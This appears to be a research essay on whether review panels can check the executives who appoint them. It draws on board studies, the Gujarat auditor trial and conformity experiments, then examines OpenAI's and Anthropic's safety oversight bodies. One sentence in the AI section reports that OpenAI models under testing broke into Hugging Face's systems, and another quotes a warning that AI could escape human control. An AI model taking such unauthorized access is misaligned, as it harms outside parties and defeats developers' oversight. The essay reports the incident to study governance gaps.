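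Researchers disagree about whether directors benefit from monitoring management closely. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that vigilant Chinese directors tended to lose directorships, and suggests that companies may prefer lax directors because they are easier to manage. Khanna and Ma also think the job market might punish directors who openly challenge management. In their view, a Chinese director needs a public reputation as an active monitor and a private one for being friendly to the people who run companies.

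Dissent also gave directors some protection from penalties. When the regulator or a stock exchange punished a company, it also penalised about 44% of the company's independent directors. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's risk to about 31%. Other directors on a dissenter's board seemed to get similar protection, although the evidence for that was weaker. Directors who expected someone else to speak up could therefore stay quiet and still benefit.

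Stiffer penalties seem to make directors more willing to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese independent directors were more likely to vote against management after the regulator punished another director in their network for negligence. The study is closer to an experiment than most evidence on boards because the punishment was for someone else's conduct.

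A director who fears a penalty can resign. China passed a securities law that greatly increased the fines for failing to detect false accounts. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* reports that more directors resigned as a result, especially from companies more likely to be misreporting. Many resigned after their board had split over a financial reporting issue. If the most worried directors leave, those who remain may vote unanimously more often just as the company's accounts become less reliable.

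### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles and colleagues measured executive control by the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They call these directors co-opted, because the chief executive probably had a say in their appointment. The share averaged 47% in their sample of large, medium and small American listed companies from 1996 to 2010.

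Boards normally become more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. In the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in co-option weakened that link by about two-thirds. For example, if a bad year would normally raise his chance of dismissal by six percentage points, it would raise that chance by only two under the more co-opted board. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay did not depend more on results, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment.

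The usual measure of board independence predicted little of this. Independent directors who had joined under the sitting chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors. But the more independent directors a board had from before the chief executive's arrival, the more likely he was to lose his job over poor results. Such directors made up 35% of the average board. A board can therefore meet every formal test of independence even if almost all its directors joined under the chief executive they supervise.

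Coles and colleagues did not observe votes on proposals, so their findings only suggest how co-opted directors might treat a chief executive's plans. Their measure of dismissal is also crude. Because companies often disguise dismissals as resignations, the researchers counted every departure before age 60 as forced, including those of people who left for a better job.

### Does co-option cause weaker oversight?

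Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays in office, because older directors retire and the board replaces them during his tenure. A chief executive who has lasted ten years has usually done well, and directors may reasonably forgive him a bad year for which they would have dismissed a newcomer. In that case, co-option and leniency would both result from past success, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model.

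Coles and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies. They also removed the part of co-option that a chief executive's time in office predicts, and got similar results. Neither step fully removes the effect of a chief executive's record, because two people who have served equally long can have very different records.

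A better test would look at cases where co-option rose for reasons unrelated to the chief executive or his performance, such as the replacement of a long-serving director who died suddenly. Coles and colleagues used a legal change in 2002, when the stock exchanges moved to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new ones, and every new director counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. The results were largely the same.

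The legal change makes it less likely that a chief executive's success explains the whole result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of loyalty. The new rules also limited his role in nominations, so he may have had less influence over these directors than over earlier ones. The directors were also new to the company and might have been slow to act because they did not yet understand it. Leniency caused by ignorance should fade as directors learn, whereas leniency caused by loyalty or gratitude might not. Coles and colleagues' alternative measure, which gives more weight to co-opted directors who have served longer, produced similar results in their main analysis, which is some evidence against the ignorance explanation.

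### Advising, sending back and dismissing

Directors often say that voting no is the least important thing they do. A board that dislikes a plan can ask for more information, advise the chief executive to change the plan, or appoint a new chief executive. If these methods work, the board will seldom need to reject a plan.

The Israeli minutes give this reply some support. Two large companies asked their boards to approve costly early-retirement plans for many employees. One board accepted a single figure for the total cost without learning the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost at once. The other received detailed figures, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting, after discussing the answers. Since both plans passed, a reader could not tell from the votes alone which board had checked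 its plan and which had hardly done so.

The boards were most assertive about appointing and dismissing executives, taking a leading part in 28% of these items compared with about 4% of all items. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year, and boards had pushed out at least two of these executives. One was the man who had stopped reporting his operating figures. Directors told him several times that he was not right for the job, and he found another one. The company publicly thanked him for his contribution, so an outsider would have thought that he left voluntarily and that the board had never opposed him.

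But his case also shows the weakness of relying on dismissal, which took many months while he kept running the company. Dismissal can prevent a chief executive's future mistakes, but it can't undo a plan the board has already approved. It is therefore a poor substitute for rejecting a plan when a single decision could do serious or irreversible harm.

This defence of boards that rarely vote no is weakest where the executive controls the board. Ministers, rather than the chief executives, had appointed the Israeli directors who pushed out their chief executives. In Coles and colleagues' American sample, the link between poor results and dismissal was much weaker where more of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office. A board that a chief executive has largely filled himself may therefore rarely refuse his proposals and also be slow to dismiss him. Its defenders would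 need to show that it changes his plans in some other way.

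## Experiments on reviewers, and on who chooses them

Researchers can't tell from company board records whether a chief executive's choice of directors weakens a board. They could find out more directly by using a lottery to decide which proposers may pick their own reviewers. Few proposers would agree to this, but in 2009 a pollution regulator in India imposed such a lottery on several hundred factories. In other experiments, researchers sent the same proposal to two committees or put students in the position of a reviewer.

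### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, has required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant was like a proposer and the auditor like a reviewer, although the auditor could only report that a plant broke the legal limits and could not close it.

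The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken the readings they reported.

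Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
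2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

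| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the limit, according to the re-check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers | about 67% | about 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system cut the gap by 81%. Under the old system, about a third of the passes auditors reported were false. Without the re-checks, an approval rate of 84.5% would not have looked suspicious.

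At plants that had hired their own auditor, 73% of the reported readings for airborne dust were just under the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the independent readings were in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of dust readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

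### The same firms under two systems

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass a reading at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This suggests that firms changed their behaviour, and that the result wasn't simply due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

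That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When Duflo and colleagues also subtracted the independent reading at each plant, the difference within audit firms pointed the same way, but the smaller sample made it too imprecise to rule out chance. Even so, plants choosing dishonest auditors probably doesn't explain all of the old system's false reports. Much of the problem seems to have been that audit firms gained by pleasing the plants that hired them.

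### Which of the four changes mattered?

The trial can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant under it got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts may also depend on one another. If nobody checked its work, a firm with an assigned plant and a guaranteed fee could still collect the fee and invent the readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win a firm business.

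The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped when the bonus started, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. The evidence is weaker than that from the lottery, because other changes at the same time could have caused the jump. For instance, the number of firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27 that year.

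Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers estimated that proper measurement cost a firm about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. A firm that did not fear being caught would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to guess.

The trial therefore supports taking both the appointment and the pay of reviewers out of the proposer's control and also checking the reviewers' work. It gives much less support to only letting an outsider pick the reviewers. Testing that change alone would require another group of plants with assigned auditors but no re-checks and no change in pay.

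### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

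A few extremely polluting plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping them, because other samples from those plants were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment once auditors began to report the truth. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but it took one of these steps more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

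Plants changed what they did because they expected honest reports, which is experimental evidence of an anticipated reaction. This effect also required somebody with the power to punish. A panel that writes honest reports for a management free to ignore them would have no such effect, unless the reports also reached a regulator, a court or the public.

Plants could also avoid review. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, although they could in theory be closed for it. The new system did not clearly change this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the plants that submitted no audit included especially dirty ones.

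Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can choose the match, and plants pay a fixed amount. The trial had lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors might eventually collude with the people re-checking them. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they counted only part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

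India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule for environmental audits. But the rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and one clause lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks. If companies can use that clause to choose their auditor for a compulsory audit, they could regain the power they lost in the Gujarat trial.

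### The same protocol before two committees

Researchers can check an auditor's report on smoke against a second measurement. But most review bodies answer questions that measurement can't settle, so researchers have to compare one group's judgement with another's.

In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) studied 50 American animal care committees. They took 150 protocols, three per committee, that the researchers' own committees had already reviewed, and had a second committee review each one. According to the study's grant summary on Grantome, the plan was to assign protocols at random, survey the roughly 500 committee members, and produce the first numerical estimate of how far such committees agree.

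The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated, and when one committee disapproved a protocol, the other had usually approved it. A researcher's chance of approval apparently depended less on the protocol than on who reviewed it. Plous and Herzog treat the result as a measure of the committees' reliability, which was very low. Reviewers also judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

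One statistical objection is that when a body refuses almost nothing, researchers have too few refusals to measure its consistency well. Suppose the first committees approved 98% of the 150 protocols, the rate mentioned earlier for animal committees judging their own institutions' work. They would have disapproved only three. If the second committees disapproved 40% of all protocols, they would have disapproved all three of those by chance about 6% of the time, so even complete agreement on the three refusals would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

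The second committees also worked under different conditions. Their decisions could not stop a colleague's project, so they risked nothing by being strict. They were less likely to know the laboratory, its staff or its earlier work, so they might have objected to gaps in the paperwork that a local member could have filled. Ethics committee records show that reviewers usually ask for changes instead of refusing, so two committees that disagreed on whether to approve a draft might still have agreed on a revised version.

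Inconsistency is also different from favouritism. If a home committee approves a protocol and an outside one rejects it, the home committee may have been protecting a colleague, or the two may have had different standards. Sending each protocol to two outside committees would help separate these explanations. If the outsiders agreed with each other but not with the home committee, that would suggest favouritism or local knowledge. If the outsiders also disagreed with each other, the problem would be that committees in general judge protocols inconsistently, and a more independent committee would not solve it.

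### Agenda control in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can isolate agenda control because participants don't have to worry about reappointment. They can therefore test Romer and Rosenthal's prediction that a proposer will push voters to the limit of what they would accept.

Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested a similar prediction by the economist William Niskanen, who thought that government bureaus could get their way with legislatures by controlling the agenda. They gave one participant a monopoly over what a voting group could consider. She could bargain from a strong position, but she could not impose her favourite among the proposals that the voters should have preferred to the status quo.

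In the first example of the setter model, the proposer gets 6 from a reviewer who wants 3. Eavey and Miller's result implies that a real proposer would often have to settle for less. Either voters must have been willing to refuse some proposals that they should accept under the model, or the proposer must have thought they were. In the second case, she would have asked for less from the start, and the voters might never have had to refuse anything.

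The proposer can also gain influence through information. In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) varied expertise and agenda control in the same committee setting. Their initial results indicated that an outsider with a monopoly on either could influence the committee. A panel that gains the right to set its own agenda may therefore still depend on the proposer for its facts, as the surveillance court does.

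Adding a second proposer does not fully solve the problem either. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey 1987), committees of three considered proposals from competing sources. The results suggest that duplicating a bureau's job was not enough to bring the benefits people expect from competition. Two departments that want the same large budget have little reason to propose a small one.

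Agenda control appears less powerful in these experiments than in the formal models. If ordinary participants bargain with someone who controls the whole agenda, agenda control alone probably doesn't explain why a panel accepts every proposal unchanged and never receives a concession. Agreement, fear or trust probably also plays a part. But a laboratory voter who rejects a low offer typically loses a small payment, while a panel member who rejects a chief executive's plan may lose her position, and rejecting a government's budget may leave a public service without money.

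### One person against a unanimous group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of several lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the group on about a third of those trials.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants and five actors in each group. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, almost the same rate as Asch found. In a replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina four years earlier, the rate was 35.4%, according to FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*. When Franzen and Mader paid participants for correct answers, their rate fell to 25%. In a version about political opinions, participants conformed 38% of the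 time.

These participants had no appointment to lose and did not answer to a chief executive. A reviewer may therefore keep quiet even when objecting carries no formal penalty, and protecting her from dismissal would not remove all the pressure to agree. However, participants contradicted a unanimous group about two-thirds of the time, which is more often than the experiments' reputation suggests.

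Asch also tried having one of the actors give the right answer. Participants then followed the majority much less often, although most of the room still disagreed with them. Franzen and Mader's main figures come from groups in which all the actors agreed, so they confirm that a unanimous majority creates pressure to conform, but not that an ally reduces it.

An ally matters most when several members have doubts. Suppose three members of a five-member panel think a proposal is bad, which is just enough to refuse it. They speak in turn, and each has a one-third chance of keeping quiet. If each decides independently, all three speak up only 30% of the time. If the first to object gives the other two enough confidence to speak, the panel refuses 67% of the time. If all three had written down their views before the discussion and stood by them, the panel would refuse every time.

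By contrast, if only one member has doubts, conformity changes the record but not the decision. On the panel whose members each independently object to 10% of proposals, 33% of proposals draw a lone objection. If a third of those lone objectors kept quiet, that share would fall to 22%, but the panel would pass the same proposals. Colleagues and outsiders would miss the warning that those objections would have given them.

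### From auditors and students to panels

The Gujarat auditors resemble paid reviewers who hope a company will hire them again. They are a poor comparison for legislators, who have to consider voters and parties and who decide what policy should be rather than report pollution readings. The old system was also so corrupt that it had a lot of room to improve. Taking appointment away from a proposer whose reviewers are already mostly honest would probably have a smaller effect.

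Re-checks are the hardest part of the reform to copy. An auditor's error came to light within weeks, but a dangerous project approved by a safety panel may cause no harm for years, or by luck may never cause any. A second panel could review a random sample of the first one's decisions. But if two competent panels disagree as often as the animal committees did, paying reviewers for agreement would mostly reward guessing what the other panel would say. This is Prendergast's "yes men" problem, with the second panel in the supervisor's place. The flawed test proposals described earlier would be a better way to check reviewers, because the right answer would not depend on anyone's opinion.

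The laboratory results are harder to apply to real reviewers, who differ from students in ways that could make them either more or less willing to object. PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* quotes Franzen and Mader's caution that their participants were students and their payments small. A panel member may care much more about getting the answer right, which should make her more willing to object. But she also has to keep working with the people she contradicts. And her question is usually much harder than comparing two lines, so when four colleagues disagree with her, she has better reason to think she is wrong.

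None of these experiments tested whether panels appointed by an executive vote differently on that executive's plans than panels appointed by someone else. A company or university with many similar panels could run that test by letting managers appoint half of them and an outside body appoint the rest, then sending both groups the same proposals, including some with planted flaws.

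## How AI developers' internal review bodies are set up

Before an AI developer releases a new model, someone has to judge whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Much of this judging happens inside the company, where management makes the proposals. The panels that check management's judgement meet in private, so this section starts with the documents that set out their powers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has one panel that advises the chief executive and another that can overrule him. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a trust that chooses most of the company's directors.

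### A panel that the chief executive appoints

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is almost completely under executive control. Its rules are in the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on the most severe risks from its models. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which he may renew. He also decides what resources go to carrying out the policy.

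The group reviews each planned release that the policy covers. It reads reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, assesses the risk that remains, and recommends what to do. When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. The chief executive or his delegate then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

He can also decide without the group. The policy states that the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by withholding its advice. Committees of the United States Congress, by contrast, can block a bill by never reporting it to the full chamber.

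The group does have some control over the information it receives. It can ask for deeper tests when a model's automated results come close to the policy's highest danger level, and can seek opinions from outside specialists. It also reviews changes to the policy, but the chief executive makes the final decision on those too, so he controls the rules the group applies as well as its membership.

Outsiders would learn little about a group that only advises from an approval rate. If OpenAI released 20 models, the group may have recommended all 20 releases, or it may have advised against five and been overruled each time. To find out, an outsider would have to compare the group's advice with the company's decisions, but the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing that advice. For major releases, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may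 redact or summarise them.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the policy. A chief executive who ignored a warning would therefore risk his staff finding out, which may restrain him more than the group's formal powers do.

A member who wants another term needs the approval of the person whose plans she assesses, so she has a reason to be lenient. But a chief executive may be more open with a group that can't overrule him, because he has little to fear from it. Adams and Ferreira used this argument to support separating a board's advisers from its supervisors. OpenAI's arrangement looks similar, so its value as a safeguard depends mostly on the supervising body.

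### A committee that can halt releases

That second body is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors. When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in 2024, OpenAI listed its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the members. Altman left the committee later that year. By November 2025 it had four members, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter chaired it, and another member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

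Much of the committee's present legal standing comes from a dispute over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, the nonprofit would have focused on philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed for changes. Under the plan they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a new for-profit company and owns about 26% of it.

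OpenAI made its safety commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its safety and security committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not to the company. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

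OpenAI's committee can look beyond the company's risk limits when it reviews a model. This power is important because management could otherwise avoid refusals by setting loose limits.

The memorandum does not cover how the committee votes or who appoints and removes its members. With four members, the voting rule could decide the outcome. Suppose decisions need three votes. If a release requires the committee's approval, two members can block it, but if it goes ahead unless the committee stops it, blocking it takes three. If each member objected independently to half of all releases, the committee would block 69% under the first rule and 31% under the second. The memorandum gives the committee a right of approval, which suggests the first rule, but Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays", which sounds more like the second.

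The documents that might settle this are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to release the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the relevant contract language. Without these documents, outsiders don't know which of the company's actions count as "safety and security" and so need the committee's approval. A narrow definition would give management a form of agenda control.

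### The same people on two boards

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, which formally gives it more power than the company's board. But the two boards had almost the same members as of early September 2026, when every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thought the October 2025 agreement offered better protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she worried about directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

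OpenAI's main answer is that these directors must put the mission first. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer train them each year on their duties to each board. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for more detail on how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

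The overlap grew in July 2026, when David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain pointed out that their banks are prominent OpenAI customers, which the company profiles on its website. That doesn't show which way they would lean on a safety question, since a bank might want early access to a powerful model but also has a lot to lose from an unsafe one.

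Shared directors also have the advantage of routinely hearing about the company's plans, while a separate board depends on what the company tells it. The memorandum tries to give Kolter the same information without making him a company director. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive, including anything on safety. Such a rule weakens the case for friendly boards, though the chief executive could still leave things he would rather not discuss out of the board papers.

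Both states also required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. He can observe the company's board but has no vote on it. His appointment seems to meet the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which calls for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean either someone who was already on the board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano, or anyone on the board at the deadline.

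Christiano also joined the safety committee. If nobody left, it now has five members. With five members, three votes are enough either to approve a release or to stop one, so the two voting rules now give the same result unless someone abstains.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might soon escape human control, with catastrophic results, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A management that wanted only agreeable reviewers would be unlikely to choose someone with these views, but he has only one vote on the board.

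### Where the committee gets its information

OpenAI's committee relies heavily on people who work for the company. *Update on safety and security practices* describes regular reports to the committee on tests of current and future models and on how released models behave, as well as regular contact with the safety and security teams.

Suppose ten models have a serious flaw and the staff's tests find it in six. A committee that rejected every model it knew was flawed would still approve the other four, and making it stricter or more independent would not change that. The surveillance court's judges likewise could not consider facts that FBI agents left out of their applications.

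Better tests and a staff of its own would help the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's members serve part-time, and the company they oversee employs the people who know its models best. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

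Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The company therefore can't simply refuse to help the committee. A more likely obstacle is that most of the directors who would demand help also sit on the company's board, which would receive the demand. An engineer on loan from the company would also still have her career there to think about.

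### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI also moved its safety department, whose staff prepare the evidence, under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, chief research officer Mark Chen said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how the company develops and launches models. It may do so, but it also means that the staff who assess models and at least some of those who build them answer to the same executive.

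The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts may differ over what counts as a team, since the Financial Times described senior staff moving to other teams to do similar work. In either case, the safety committee still depends on these specialists, who report to company managers.

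A larger change concerned the timing of reviews. In July, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A panel that reviews only releases has nothing to vote on at that stage. The April 2025 policy required safeguards during development, but only for models at or approaching its highest danger level.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The existing version describes the safety committee as part of a single OpenAI board and does not mention the Foundation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document why training is safe before continuing certain training runs on their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn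 this into a rule.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could reach the public. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. "May" could be loose wording in a blog post, but if OpenAI means it literally, management can choose which of the new reviews either body sees. Earlier reviews would then improve testing, but not necessarily independent oversight.

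OpenAI has also sought outside advice. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists who would work closely with the company's teams. Like the Safety Advisory Group, the council was to be an advisory body.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's main safeguard is the way its directors are chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which gives them control of the other three seats.

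The trust's four directors outnumber the three chosen by the founders by only one. If the founders' three always support management, the board can refuse a proposal only when all four of the trust's directors object, so management needs to win over just one of them. If each of the four independently objects to 80% of bad proposals, the board refuses 41% of them. If each objects to 90%, the board refuses 66%. Directors who talk to one another would probably do better, and the founders' three might object too.

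The trust can replace a director who gives in too easily. That could make its directors firmer with management, since keeping their seats depends on the trustees rather than the chief executive. But the trustees would have to learn that a director had given in, and replacing the director would not undo the release of a dangerous model.

The trustees' independence is also open to question, because the founders helped to choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on their independence. He called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts". The founders may well have picked people who would stand up to them. The structure is difficult to change, which protects good trustees from pressure but would also make bad ones harder to replace.

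The founders' votes can also block outside investors, whether those investors want faster releases or think the founders are being reckless. The investors couldn't outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

Separate trustees can pick most of Anthropic's directors, but those directors can restrain a release only if the decision reaches the board. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for investors, does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's documents are more specific about who can halt a release, but most of the people with that power also help run the business.

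### The case for keeping review inside

Developers have reasonable arguments for reviewing their own models. The first is that they have much of the existing knowledge about these models, and an outsider might not know which test to ask for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) gives this expertise as a reason why California's law lets developers design their own risk management.

Insiders can also see information that a company can't safely publish, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon or how the company protects that model from theft. They can act quickly too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a fast track for when the company's understanding of a danger suddenly changes, and a group already familiar with the model could use this track within hours. An outside panel might first need security clearances, lawyers and several weeks of reading.

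These are good reasons for insiders to run the tests and give advice, but weaker reasons for management to appoint the people who judge the results. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations when researchers assigned and paid them than when the factories did, so independence did not require giving up expertise. A developer could keep its specialists and let somebody else choose, pay and reappoint them. An independent committee could also work to a deadline, so speed need not be an obstacle.

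The critics' main difficulty is a lack of information. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to disclose much, so outsiders find it hard to judge how well a company is governed. This secrecy may hide a weak committee, but it would also hide a strong one that settled its objections in private.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets AI developers decide much of how their internal review bodies are set up. Companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind those methods, while government bodies check their claims. The law can therefore give legal force to a company's internal rules without guaranteeing that its reviewers are independent. The approach has spread to New York and Illinois.

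OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with SB 53 and European Union rules. It defines severe harm to include an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI can't release it without further safeguards. But for details of who decides, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

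Not For Private Gain considers the newer document a weaker version of the older one. The newer document applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally. In the older policy, OpenAI says it will work with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, but in the newer one it says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI says the newer document covers its legal obligations, while the older one also covers practices that go beyond them.

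That division makes sense for a company that wants to avoid fines. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI could face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks its own legal framework. A company that promises in such a framework to have an independent panel review every release breaks that promise if the panel misses one, while a company that says only that it may consult a panel can hardly break its promise at all. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless the state also sets a minimum. One of the choices California faces as it implements the law, according to Ziosi, is how detailed these frameworks should be.

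The safety committee has a limited role in changing OpenAI's newer document. The legal department oversees updates and presents the important ones to the committee "for oversight". The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also receives them, because it oversees these risks for European purposes. OpenAI must publish important changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

The October 2025 memorandum goes further than this on who reviews releases. It keeps the committee's chair off the company's board and lets the committee halt a release. It also gives California's attorney general regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. But OpenAI is the only developer it binds, and OpenAI accepted it when it needed the state not to oppose its restructuring.

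| Question | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | The chief executive or his delegate, for one-year terms | The memorandum leaves this open, but the chair can't be a company director | The founders helped to choose the first trustees |
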